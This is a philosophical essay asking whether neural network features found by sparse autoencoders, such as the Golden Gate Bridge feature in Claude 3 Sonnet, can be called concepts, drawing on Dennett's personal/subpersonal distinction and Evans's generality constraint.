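# Personal and subpersonal levels in attributing concepts to neural network features

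## What neural network features are and why they are called concepts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels of description. At the personal level, people ascribe psychological states to a whole thinker, as when they say that Maria is thinking about a bridge. At the subpersonal level, they ascribe states or processes to a thinker's parts, as when they say that certain cells in Maria's visual cortex respond to vertical edges. A "thinker" here is whatever whole has the thoughts, whether or not it is human, conscious or responsible.

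The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have found internal patterns that track recognisable things, such as a famous bridge, sadness, or mistakes in computer code. They call these patterns features, and often call them the network's concepts. Yet on one influential philosophical view, only a whole thinker can have a concept. If that view is right, features may be the wrong thing to study to find out which concepts a network has, however closely they track things like the bridge. Whether this objection succeeds depends partly on what features are and partly on what people mean by "concept".

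### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. It does this in a series of layers. At each layer, the network has a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token it has read, and the next layer computes new vectors from these using arithmetic fixed during training. In a large model, each vector has thousands of entries, one for each artificial neuron in the layer.

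Most neurons do not stand for a single thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Researchers therefore look for combinations of neurons, which can be described geometrically. Three numbers fix a point in a room, and several thousand numbers fix a point in a space that nobody can picture but where the same arithmetic works. A direction in that space specifies how much of each neuron goes into a combination. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents an entity or property as a direction, and the distance the activation vector reaches along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

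Take a layer with only three neurons, and suppose that its activation vector for some token is (3, 1, 2). Let the feature's direction be (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0 + 0.64 = 1. To find how far the activation reaches along it, multiply the lists entry by entry and add:

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4

This number, 3.4, is the projection of the activation onto the direction. What it measures depends on the feature. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) suggest that for a gradable property such as loudness, the number may track how much of the property the text describes. Being the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't come in degrees, so for an entity like this they read the number as how strongly the input makes that entity relevant to predicting what comes next.

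Researchers can also change the number and see how the output changes. Ablation removes the feature by setting its value to zero. In this example, that means subtracting 3.4 times the direction, or (2.04, 0, 2.72), which leaves (0.96, 1, −0.72). The later layers then run on the altered vector, and any difference in the output is the effect of the removal. Steering sets the feature to a value the researchers choose. To raise it from 3.4 to 10, they add 6.6 times the direction to the original vector and get (6.96, 1, 7.28). The middle neuron stays at 1 in both cases because the direction's middle component is zero.

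A three-dimensional space can contain at most three mutually perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks seem to get around this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so a layer can hold many more features than it has neurons, but the features overlap. Suppose a second feature lies along (0, 0.6, 0.8). The original activation has a component of 2.2 in that direction, which falls to 0.024 after the ablation. An experimenter who knew only about the first feature would therefore have almost erased the second by accident. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller than in this example, but they do not vanish.

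None of these directions comes with a label, and finding them is the job of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on activation vectors recorded from the model. Its encoder assigns each of a very large number of candidate features a value of zero or more. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector x as a weighted sum of the feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant b:

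x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Under both pressures the autoencoder settles on a dictionary of directions, of which any given token needs only a few. Nobody specifies in advance what the directions should stand for. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and name it afterwards. (The encoder has its own weights and cuts negative values off at zero, so the value it gives a feature need not equal the plain projection in the worked example.)

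### The Golden Gate Bridge experiment

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. They trained three autoencoders, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The model could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them, so the lack of a feature in a dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks the corresponding knowledge.

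The best-known feature is number 31164353 in the largest dictionary. Almost all of its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. It activated more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

The name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" needs to be tested in two ways. One is for specificity, which is whether the text concerns the bridge when the feature is active. The team asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about a thousand activating passages on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). The ratings fitted the name very well when the feature was strongly active, but fell when it was weakly active. An online critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the feature's activations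 are irrelevant to the bridge, so naming features after their strongest examples gives a false sense of security. This is compatible with the ratings, since weak activations may greatly outnumber strong ones. Templeton and colleagues answer that the largest activations have the most influence on behaviour. That seems a fair reason for the name, but it leaves the weaker activations unexplained.

Sensitivity, conversely, is whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. The evidence for this is thinner. The team had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale, so they spot-checked the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every case the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This is impressive evidence that the feature does not depend on English spelling. But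 the check covered only a handful of sentences, all of which introduce the bridge by name, so Beckmann and Queloz go somewhat further than it supports when they describe the feature as reliably active across varied references.

The researchers then steered the model by clamping the feature, which means holding it at a fixed value for every token. They set it to ten times the highest value it had reached on the autoencoder's training data. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model had answered that it had none and was an artificial intelligence. In the reply that Beckmann and Queloz reproduce, the steered model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge. My physical form is the iconic bridge itself", and went on to describe the orange colour, the towers and the cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a steered version called Golden Gate Claude.

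The result shows that pushing activations in this direction leads the later layers to produce text about the bridge, even in unrelated conversations, so the feature affects the output and doesn't merely correlate with the topic. The result is less clear about what the feature does at ordinary levels, because the push is so large. If the feature in the three-neuron example never rose above 4 on ordinary text, ten times its maximum would be 40, and the activation would go from (3, 1, 2) to (24.96, 1, 31.28), a vector more than ten times as long as the original. Templeton and colleagues report that they usually had to go beyond the natural range to get interesting effects, and that at around a hundred times the maximum the model typically produced nonsense such as endless repetition. Their plausible guess is that related features normally rise together, so a single feature has to be pushed much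 higher to have an effect by itself.

Ablation is the gentler test because it removes a feature where it is naturally active. The same team gave the model an unfinished text in which John says he wants to be alone right now, ending with "John feels". They then set each active feature to zero in turn and measured the change in the model's probability of "sad" relative to "happy". The two features whose removal had the largest effect were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Across this text and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and the effect of removing it was only about 0.12. Because a strongly active feature can have very little effect on the output, evidence about what activates a feature isn't enough to show what it does.

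### How researchers use the word

Anthropic has described the bridge feature in different ways. When it announced Golden Gate Claude, it called the feature a concept, saying it had found "millions of concepts" in the model's "mind" (Anthropic's quotation marks), including "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". In its lay summary of the research, it wrote more loosely of features "corresponding to" cities, people and chemical elements. The technical paper's wording varies too. It introduces features as "meaningful concepts" that networks represent as directions, and later mentions "the concepts the model uses" to build a representation of its own character as an assistant. But Templeton and colleagues also caution that a feature for deception does not show that the model lies, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

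Later formulations are more guarded. Beckmann and Queloz call features "functionally analogous" to human concepts because features bring many different presentations of one thing under a single representation. Barez and colleagues distinguish features from concepts. They define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", which humans may or may not have a word for. A feature is a geometric structure in activation space that is "a manipulable manifestation of a concept". Its activation must predict the presence of the concept, and interventions on it must change the behaviour associated with the concept. They add that other structures in the same network may serve the same concept.

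The looser usage persists alongside the careful one. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented in *Circuits Updates* an improved tool for reading out "the concepts that a model represents" at its intermediate layers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces a way to translate activations into ordinary sentences, says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

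Sparse autoencoders are still in use in late 2026. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant. But few specialists now treat an autoencoder's dictionary of features as an inventory of what a network contains. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that when two autoencoders are trained on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of their features match, although broader groups of related features are more stable. They also consider the linear representation hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

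The aims of the field have also shifted. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to safety. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to decompose networks completely into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less. Another is a series of incidents of unwanted behaviour that need investigating. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on "what a model was 'thinking' when it acted". This is a question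 about the whole model, which interpretability researchers try to answer with evidence about its parts, so the shift to practical work makes the relation between the personal and subpersonal levels, if anything, more pressing.

### Three things called a concept

Part of the difficulty is that "concept" was ambiguous long before anyone applied it to networks.

In one sense, a concept is an ability that belongs to a person. Someone who has the concept of a bridge can judge that a structure is a bridge, infer that it crosses something, and wonder whether a ruin used to be one. Gareth Evans, whose work supplies half of the objection to calling features concepts, thought of concepts in this way. Many cognitive scientists instead use "concept" to mean a mental representation, an item inside a mind that stands for bridges and that mental processes can store, retrieve and combine with others. In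 the tradition of Gottlob Frege, a concept is an abstract constituent of thoughts. The thought that the bridge is long and the thought that the bridge is orange share such a constituent, whoever thinks them.

The senses of "concept" differ in how many concepts they count when two people think the same thing. Suppose Ana and Ben are both thinking that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange. Each has a separate ability to think about the bridge, and an injury could take away one and leave the other. Each also has a separate mental representation. But they share a single abstract constituent, which is how they can be thinking the same thing.

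The three accounts of concepts also differ in what an experimenter could do to a concept. Someone could hold an internal representation at ten times its usual strength, but an abstract constituent of thoughts has no strength to increase. Abilities do come in degrees, but it would be odd to describe the steered Claude as ten times better at thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. If anything, it became worse, since it applied the bridge's name to itself. So when researchers call the bridge feature a concept, the charitable reading is that they mean a mental representation or something close to one, though the "unit of information" in the definition by Barez and colleagues is closer to the abstract sense.

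Philosophers distinguish the content of a state, which is what it represents, from its vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that carries the content. The ink of a printed word is its vehicle, and printing the word "bridge" larger doesn't make it represent a larger bridge. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the candidate vehicle is activation along one direction, and the candidate content is the Golden Gate Bridge. Concept possession, by contrast, belongs to a thinker that can use a concept in thought, for instance in judging, inferring and recombining. "Feature 31164353 responds to the Golden Gate Bridge" describes a part of the model, and the 2024 experiments support it well, at least for strong activations. Further argument is needed to infer from this that "Claude 3 Sonnet has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge", which is a claim about the whole model.

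## Dennett's distinction between persons and their parts

Dennett drew the distinction in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), his first book, using pain as his main example. Suppose Maria touches a hot stove, snatches her hand away and cries out. If asked why she moved her hand, she can say that it hurt, and if asked where it hurt, she can say in her finger. But she cannot say how she can tell that the pain is in her finger and not in her elbow. She can just tell, without working it out from evidence.

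Dennett thought that explanation in terms of the person and her sensations ends at this point. Maria is in pain, she knows which part of her hurts, and this made her react. Any further explanation has to come from what he called "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system", where some fibres carry impulses from the finger to the spinal cord and others make the muscles of the arm contract.

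But none of the fibres hurts, and none of the impulses is unpleasant. Dennett concluded that when we leave the personal level, "in a very real sense we abandon the subject matter of pains as well". Nerves are involved in pain, but he thought an account of them explains how an arm came to move, which is different from explaining Maria's pain. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, a defence of the 1969 version, gives a further reason, based on how pain compels people. Maria can't keep her hand on the stove because she finds the pain unbearable, which is different from the way a law of nature makes a dropped plate fall. A list of causes and effects in her nerves leaves out how unbearable the pain is to her.

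Dennett had earlier been more hopeful about explaining pain in terms of nerves. In his 1965 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*, he also held that compulsion is what makes pain painful, but he described compulsion in neural terms. On this account, incoming signals compel a movement when their link to the outgoing signals is so strong that no other signals normally override it. The thesis already contains the view of language behind his later argument, which is that people look for a thing named by "pain" because the word is a noun. Dennett pointed out that nobody looks for the thrall when Keats's knight is "in thrall". If English speakers said "I'm enpained" instead of "I'm in pain", they would lose no meaning and might stop looking for an inner object.

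The 1969 book treats thinking in the same way. In *Content and Consciousness Revisited* (2015), edited by Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard, Sam Wilkinson illustrates this with Dennett's example, "Tom is thinking of Spain". On this view, philosophers should say under what conditions the sentence is true of Tom, but they don't have to find an item in his brain that is his thought of Spain. If we replace Tom with Claude 3 Sonnet and Spain with the Golden Gate Bridge, the search for the model's concept among its activations begins to look like a search for something that need not exist.

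Dennett took much of this from Gilbert Ryle, who supervised his thesis, and from Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Ryle's best-known example, a visitor sees Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor makes a category mistake by treating the university as one more building. According to Hornsby, Ryle and Wittgenstein both thought that for some questions about persons, it is a mistake to expect an answer about internal machinery. Dennett granted that his distinction was in one respect not new. In 2015 he wrote that he had arrived at it by trying to work out "what on earth Ryle was doing and how he could get away with it".

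Dennett did not share the indifference to science that he found among Ryle's admirers. In his first term at Oxford, a discussion group considered what to say about someone who tries to raise an arm that has gone numb. Dennett suggested finding out what happens in the brain, and the others stared at him in disbelief. His later readers disagree about whether the distinction reflects his training under Ryle or his interest in the brain.

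### The autonomist and functionalist readings

Hornsby and John McDowell hold that personal-level explanation is autonomous, meaning that it needs no support from the subpersonal level. It explains what people do by giving their reasons. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, your thought explains what you did, and if you had thought otherwise, you would have taken a different bus. According to Hornsby, there is no further puzzle about how your thinking could affect where your body goes. She contrasts persons with gases. The gas laws explain how a gas behaves when heated or compressed, and the motion of its molecules explains the same behaviour again. She argues that there is no equivalent of the molecular theory for persons.

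Drayson's 2014 survey, *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, quotes McDowell's view that explanations by reasons make things intelligible because they are "revealed to be, or to approximate to being, as they rationally ought to be". Explaining why you boarded a bus means showing that it made sense, given what you believed and wanted. An account of your neurons can show that one event led to another under a general law, but no such law shows that anything made sense, so the account would leave out what the original explanation was for. McDowell allows that facts about a person's parts enable the person to think, but he denies that they constitute the thinking.

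This argument is about kinds of explanation and does not by itself show that a thought and a brain event are different things. Donald Davidson accepted that explanation by reasons is autonomous, but held that each particular mental event is also a physical event under another description. Hornsby and McDowell reject that identity. So a critic who relies on autonomy to argue that no activation in a network could be a thought needs a further premise, which some autonomists deny.

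Functionalists read the distinction differently. They hold that the simpler capacities of a person's parts explain the person's capacities. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, illustrates the idea with two explanations of a broken window. The window broke when it did because someone threw a stone, but glass shatters the way it does because of its molecular structure. She calls an explanation that cites earlier events horizontal, and one that cites a thing's components vertical. Everyday explanations by beliefs and desires are horizontal. Subpersonal explanations are vertical, but they describe the components in psychological terms, for instance as storing or comparing information.

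In the model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch published in 1974, one subsystem stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a third coordinates the two. A person adding 47 and 38 in their head relies on more than one of these subsystems. They might use the first to keep repeating the numbers while the third directs attention to the units and then to the tens.

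One objection to such explanations is that they put little people, or homunculi, inside the head. If a little adder inside Maria explains how she adds, we need a still smaller adder to explain how the little one does it, and so on without end. In 1961, the psychologist Fred Attneave saw that we can stop the regress by making each part less capable than the whole it helps to explain. If we repeat this step often enough, we reach parts so simple that we no longer need psychological words to describe them. In a calculating machine, one such part might be a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. We can use physics to explain how the circuit works, without supposing that it knows any arithmetic.

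Functionalists use "subpersonal" for psychological explanation applied to a person's parts, whereas Hornsby and McDowell use it for explanation that is not psychological. Hornsby adds that contrasting parts with wholes would not capture what is special about persons, since a gas and its molecules also differ as whole and part. In Drayson's view, autonomists use Dennett's terms for a distinction that is really Wilfrid Sellars's, between a "space of reasons" governed by norms and a space of causes governed by laws. She points out that Dennett's main example, pain, isn't a case of acting for a reason.

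*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, disputes this by returning to the 1969 text. It finds that Dennett is an autonomist about pain but a functionalist about reasons, because he holds that my real reason for an action is the one whose content belongs to an information-processing event among the action's causes. It finds that he is neither about consciousness, where he lets facts about parts change what a word for persons means. He replaces the ordinary word "aware" with two technical terms that apply to whole persons but have subpersonal criteria, one of which depends on what reaches the part of the system that produces speech.

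The passage about reasons is awkward for Hornsby because in it an event inside the brain determines which reason a person acted for. The pain passage is equally awkward for anyone who thinks Dennett introduced the subpersonal level only to justify psychological talk about parts. But Drayson herself had written that Dennett at first left the relation between the levels open. It is still disputed whether autonomists and functionalists give rival answers to the same question, as the 2026 paper maintains, or answer different ones.

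In *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023), Dänzer recommends a "thin" version of the distinction, which assumes no contested view of the mind and applies first of all to descriptive statements. This version is useful here because neither side has to reject it. It classes statements about what the bridge feature responds to as subpersonal and statements about which concepts Claude has as personal, but leaves open whether evidence for one kind of statement could be evidence for the other.

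### Dennett's later view

In the early 1970s Dennett introduced the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what a system will do by assuming that it is rational and ignoring how it works inside. One could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits. One could also predict it from the computer's program, assuming that it works as designed. But it is usually far easier to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move, and then working out what a good move would be.

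Dennett came to think that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system that this strategy predicts well enough. This is a form of interpretationism, which some philosophers now extend to language models. It allows nonhuman systems to have beliefs. Dennett placed ascribing beliefs to a person and to a chess computer on a single scale from more literal to more fanciful uses, with no sharp line between them.

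The strategy doesn't explain why a system is so predictable. To explain that, Dennett turned to decomposition. By *Brainstorms* (1978), he was describing subpersonal theories in functionalist terms, as theories that analyse a person into subsystems and explain the person's behaviour by how those subsystems interact. In a passage that Drayson quotes, Dennett imagines a researcher who wants a computer to understand questions in English. The researcher splits this into smaller problems, such as recognising that something is a question, telling subject from predicate and ignoring irrelevant ways of parsing the sentence. These still sound like tasks for someone with a mind, but the researcher keeps splitting them until only plainly mechanical tasks remain.

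In 1969, Dennett held that turning to the nervous system meant abandoning the subject of pain. He later wanted an account of parts, and of the parts of those parts, to show how something mechanical could understand a question. He discusses this change in a reply, in Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard's collection, to Wilkinson's chapter on the early and late versions of the distinction. He agrees that he "drifted away" from two of Ryle's ideas without explicitly giving them up. He still thought that the personal level was non-mechanistic, but he had stopped stressing that personal explanations are, and he had come to care more about predicting people than about making sense of them. He writes that he had wanted to bridge the gap between meaning and mechanism, not defend it.

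Wilkinson uses delusions after brain damage to show why this matters. Some patients, for example, insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative. If having beliefs depends on being predictable as a rational agent, such patients lack mental states to the extent that the intentional stance fails to predict them. On the 1969 version, a personal explanation can still make sense of their unpredictable behaviour.

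Others disagree about how far Dennett moved. In a critical notice of Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Sedivy (1995) argues that the book breaks with the original distinction because it uses facts about brain processes to deny that conscious experience has the features it seems to have. Elton (2000), in *Consciousness*, maintains that Dennett kept the levels sharply apart throughout, and that critics have misunderstood what he meant by ascribing content to parts of the brain. Dennett's own account, that his view drifted, fits the texts better than either a clean break or complete constancy.

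This matters when someone cites Dennett against the study of features. The pain passage does support the complaint that activations are the wrong place to look for a model's concepts, but his remarks on reasons in the same book do not, and most of what he wrote later counts against it. Critics may still use the pain argument, since it isn't a bad argument just because Dennett moved on from it. But they then need Hornsby's and McDowell's case for autonomy, and can't rely on Dennett's authority. They also have to show that what holds for pain holds for concepts. It is easy to see how a description of nerves could leave out the awfulness of pain, but having a concept is less obviously a matter of how anything feels. It shows in what a thinker can do, and abilities are what functionalists try to explain by decomposition.

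The functionalist reading doesn't justify calling features concepts either. If the parts must be simpler than the whole, then whatever the bridge feature contributes to Claude's ability to think about the bridge, it cannot be a smaller version of that ability. A direction in activation space is closer to what functionalists call an internal state, which some parts of the network produce and others use, and is not a subsystem with its own function.

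### The mereological fallacy

Even modest psychological talk about parts has its critics. The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that brain scientists who write of the brain as thinking, deciding or interpreting commit a "mereological fallacy" (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). They ascribe to a part something that only the whole can do. The charge goes back to Wittgenstein's remark that only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, can we say that it sees, is blind, or is conscious. The argument can be reconstructed as follows:

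1. We apply words such as "thinks" and "decides" to something on the basis of what it says and does.
2. Only a whole living animal, or something that behaves like one, says and does things of the right kind.
3. A brain, or a part of a brain, does not behave like a living animal.
4. It makes no sense to apply a word to something that could not meet the conditions for its use.
5. So it makes no sense to say that a brain, or a part of one, thinks or decides.

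In the passage that Drayson quotes, Bennett and Hacker hold that psychological predicates "apply essentially to the whole living animal, not to its parts", and that denying them of the brain, for example by saying that it doesn't think, makes no more sense than asserting them. Some other predicates do apply to both a whole and its parts. An orchestra can play too loudly, and so can its second trumpet. The conclusion therefore depends on whether psychological predicates are special in the way stated in the premises.

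In his 2007 reply, Dennett disputes the third premise. He says it is a surprising empirical discovery that parts of our brains do things strikingly like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions. He considers what they do "enough like these personal level behaviors to warrant stretching ordinary usage to cover it". Wittgenstein himself had allowed psychological terms to apply to whatever behaves like a human being, and nobody can tell without empirical investigation whether some part of the brain does.

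The reply succeeds against the claim that such descriptions are nonsense. Scientists often extend words, and a psychologist who says that the visual system "guesses" can usually explain what that means. But by calling this "stretching", Dennett concedes something to Bennett and Hacker. If "decides" has a stretched sense when applied to parts, we can't argue from that sense to the ordinary one without showing that the two are alike in the relevant respect. An interpretability researcher can define "concept" so that a direction in activation space counts as one, but can't conclude from that definition that the model has the concept in the sense in which Maria has it. Drayson also separates the charge of nonsense from the worry about homunculi, since psychological words could make sense when applied to a part and still not explain anything.

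McGinn, in *Information and the Brain*, makes a version of the charge against the idiom that neurons send information, which most scientists regard as harmless. People send information, he writes, because they know things and intend to communicate them. Neurons know nothing, so they send no information, although a person may use neurons to send it, much as one uses a telephone. McGinn doesn't think this error threatens cognitive science, which could drop the idiom. His complaint is fair when "information" is left undefined, but it has less force when the word has a technical definition, such as the degree to which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In that sense, the bridge feature can carry information about a text without knowing or intending anything. Anthropic's statement that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" is more open to McGinn's complaint, because it attributes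 thoughts to Claude.

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Carrie Figdor gives a bolder defence of psychological talk about parts. Neuroscientists say that a cell in the visual cortex "prefers" vertical lines if it fires most when vertical lines are in view, and Figdor argues that they mean this literally. Part of her case is that scientists now use the same mathematical models for the behaviour of people and of much simpler things, including neurons, which suggests that the same psychological word refers to the same kind of process in both. Drayson rejected this view in *Why I Am Not a Literalist* (2020). In her 2012 paper, she had noted that some philosophers treat psychological descriptions of parts merely as aids for finding the underlying mechanism, useful whether or not the psychological states are real.

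Shared mathematics does seem too weak to settle the matter. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and the current in a simple electrical circuit, but that doesn't mean the current bounces. And even if Figdor is right that a cell in a cat's brain literally prefers vertical lines, the cat may have no interest in them. Similarly, even if a feature literally had a concept, this would not show that the model had it.

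### Who counts as a person

Whether Dennett's distinction can apply to a machine depends on what "person" means. In a demanding sense, a person is a rational and reflective agent whom others can hold responsible for what they do, which excludes infants and most or all other animals. Most cognitive scientists use a much less demanding sense, in which a person is an individual cognitive system as opposed to its components. They will describe a rat as bold or timid, and an artificial system as competent in a language, without implying that either is responsible for what it does.

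Hornsby's version leans towards the demanding sense. The personal level, as she understands it, concerns beings that feel and that act on reasons, and she treats the contrast between a person and a person's parts as a very special case of the contrast between an animal and its parts. Someone who accepts this can reasonably doubt that a language model has a personal level at all. That doubt would count as much against ascribing concepts to the model because of its conversation as against ascribing them to its features.

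Only the undemanding sense clearly fits present artificial systems. A language model answers questions, follows instructions and makes mistakes, and no single direction in its activation space does any of these things. This is enough to separate statements about the whole from statements about its parts, but it doesn't show that the whole has beliefs or concepts, just as calling a thermostat a system doesn't show that the thermostat has them.

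Some philosophers would reject the personal level even for human beings. In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, Rupert argues that from the standpoint of cognitive science there appears to be no such level, and hence that the self cannot be found there. If he is right, there is no personal level for an objection to reserve concepts for. Using this argument to defend interpretability research would have a serious drawback, however, because it would leave Maria, as well as Claude, without a concept of a bridge. Those who keep the personal level need an account of what a whole must be able to do to have a concept, which Dennett's distinction doesn't provide. Gareth Evans, who also distinguished a person from a part of the person's brain, offered such an account.

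## Evans on concepts as abilities of a thinker

Evans gave his account in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), a book about how people manage to think and talk about particular things. He died in 1980 before finishing it, and John McDowell edited it for publication. The account rests on a condition that Evans called the generality constraint.

### The generality constraint

Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, illustrates the constraint with two ordinary thoughts, that Sally is tall and that Mary is short. Anyone who can think both of these can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. It would be very strange to meet someone who had the first two thoughts but for whom the other two were simply out of reach. Evans made this a condition on having such thoughts at all. If a thinker can think that a is F, then:

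- the thinker can also think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception;
- the thinker can also think that b is F, for every object b that they can think about.

Suppose that Maria can think about three people and has a conception of three properties. Under the constraint, she can think every thought in this grid:

| | tall | short | hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sally** | Sally is tall | Sally is short | Sally is hungry |
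| **Mary** | Mary is tall | Mary is short | Mary is hungry |
| **Ben** | Ben is tall | Ben is short | Ben is hungry |

If Maria now learns what it is to be left-handed, she gains three thoughts at once, one in each row. In general, m objects and n properties give m × n thoughts, but Maria needs only m + n abilities to think them, plus the ability to combine an object with a property. With 50 people and 40 properties, she could think 2,000 thoughts using 90 abilities and the ability to combine them.

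The constraint concerns what Maria can think, so it doesn't matter whether she believes that Ben is short or is certain that he isn't. It also doesn't imply that she can think infinitely many thoughts, which is a separate claim called the productivity of thought. Evans meant the constraint to hold only ideally. A blow to the head might stop Maria from thinking that Ben is hungry, but it wouldn't show that she had never been able to think that Ben is tall. Philosophers disagree about odd combinations, such as the thought that Churchill is a prime number. Christopher Peacocke, who developed Evans's ideas, restricts each predicate to the things it could sensibly apply to, whereas Grzankowski sees no good reason to exclude the thought about Churchill.

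### Abilities and inner items

On Evans's explanation, Maria's thoughts fit the grid because each draws on two abilities. When she thinks that Sally is tall, she exercises her ability to think of Sally and her ability to think of something as tall. She can also use the first to think that Sally is hungry and the second to think that Ben is tall.

In the passage that Grzankowski quotes, Evans describes a structured thought as "a complex of the exercise of several distinct conceptual abilities". He preferred this to explaining a thought's structure by its being composed of several elements. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that people think in a "language of thought", so that Maria's thought that Sally is tall involves a sentence in her head, with one symbol that refers to Sally and another that stands for being tall. On Evans's view, a thought is structured in the way that singing while playing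 the guitar is. The performance has a structure because the same person could sing without playing or play without singing, and we can say this without knowing what goes on inside the performer.

However, the abilities must help explain why a thinker's thoughts show this pattern. A creature could have nine unconnected dispositions, one for each cell of the grid. It could think all nine thoughts, and so show the right pattern, but it would have no general ability to think of Sally. If it acquired the thought that Sally is left-handed, we would have no reason to expect that it could also think this of Ben. Heck, in *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, uses this kind of case to separate a weak form of the constraint, which requires only the pattern, from a strong form, which requires that a thinker have the pattern because they have the separate abilities. Heck takes Evans to have meant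 the strong form.

For Evans, to have the concept of a horse is to have an ability to think of a thing as a horse. This ability partly explains how someone can believe that Trigger was a horse or that horses have four legs, so having the concept is more than having a certain range of beliefs. Some philosophers would say instead that having the concept just is being able to have such beliefs. As Heck points out, Evans's view makes it an empirical question whether anyone has concepts, and the abilities themselves still need explaining. The view therefore leaves room for a theory of the inner states that make Maria's abilities possible, perhaps even one that includes Fodor's symbols. But Evans rejects the idea that having such items as parts is what it is for a thought to have a structure.

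Evans also tried to show why thinkers must meet the constraint. Lievers's *The Structure of Thoughts* traces his argument to the claim that, to think that Sally is tall, Maria must know what it would be for that thought to be true. Evans held that this knowledge results from two other pieces of knowledge, one about Sally and one about being tall. The first involves knowing what makes Sally one particular thing among others of her kind. For example, someone can think of a number as the number of planets, but Cussins explains in *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought* that they can make sense of the idea that this number is even only if they know what it would be for it to be a particular number in the series, such as eight. For Evans, the fundamental way of thinking of a number is as a particular number in the series. He thought there was an equivalent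 for physical objects, based on what kind of thing they are and where they are in space.

Peacocke objected that Evans's argument for the constraint relies on a questionable theory of what makes an object the one it is. The theory does seem demanding, since people often recognise and think about things without knowing what kind of thing they are. Peacocke's own argument assumes less. He says that to have a concept is to know what it is for something to be what the concept refers to. If Maria knows this for Ben and for being hungry, and understands how the two combine, she already knows what it would be for Ben to be hungry. Lievers complains that Peacocke's version is so abstract that it treats the link between thought and perception as an afterthought. But this is a dispute about why the constraint holds, and someone who finds Evans's argument unconvincing can still accept the constraint.

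### Information without concepts

Many states represent something without meeting any such condition. Evans's example is how the brain works out where a sound comes from. Suppose Maria's ears are 20 centimetres apart and sound travels at 340 metres per second. A sound from directly to her left travels up to 0.2 metres further to reach her right ear, so it arrives there about 0.6 milliseconds later. For a sound from 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead, the extra distance is 0.2 × sin 30° = 0.1 metres and the delay is about 0.3 milliseconds. To work out the direction from the delay, her brain must in some way take account of the speed of sound and the distance between her ears.

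Evans was willing to say that the brain represents both quantities, but nobody would conclude that it can also represent the speed of light or the distance between two trees. The sound-locating system can represent these quantities without being able to recombine their parts to represent others. Grzankowski mentions a similar example from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a creature can detect a hawk diving on a beetle but can't represent a beetle diving on a hawk.

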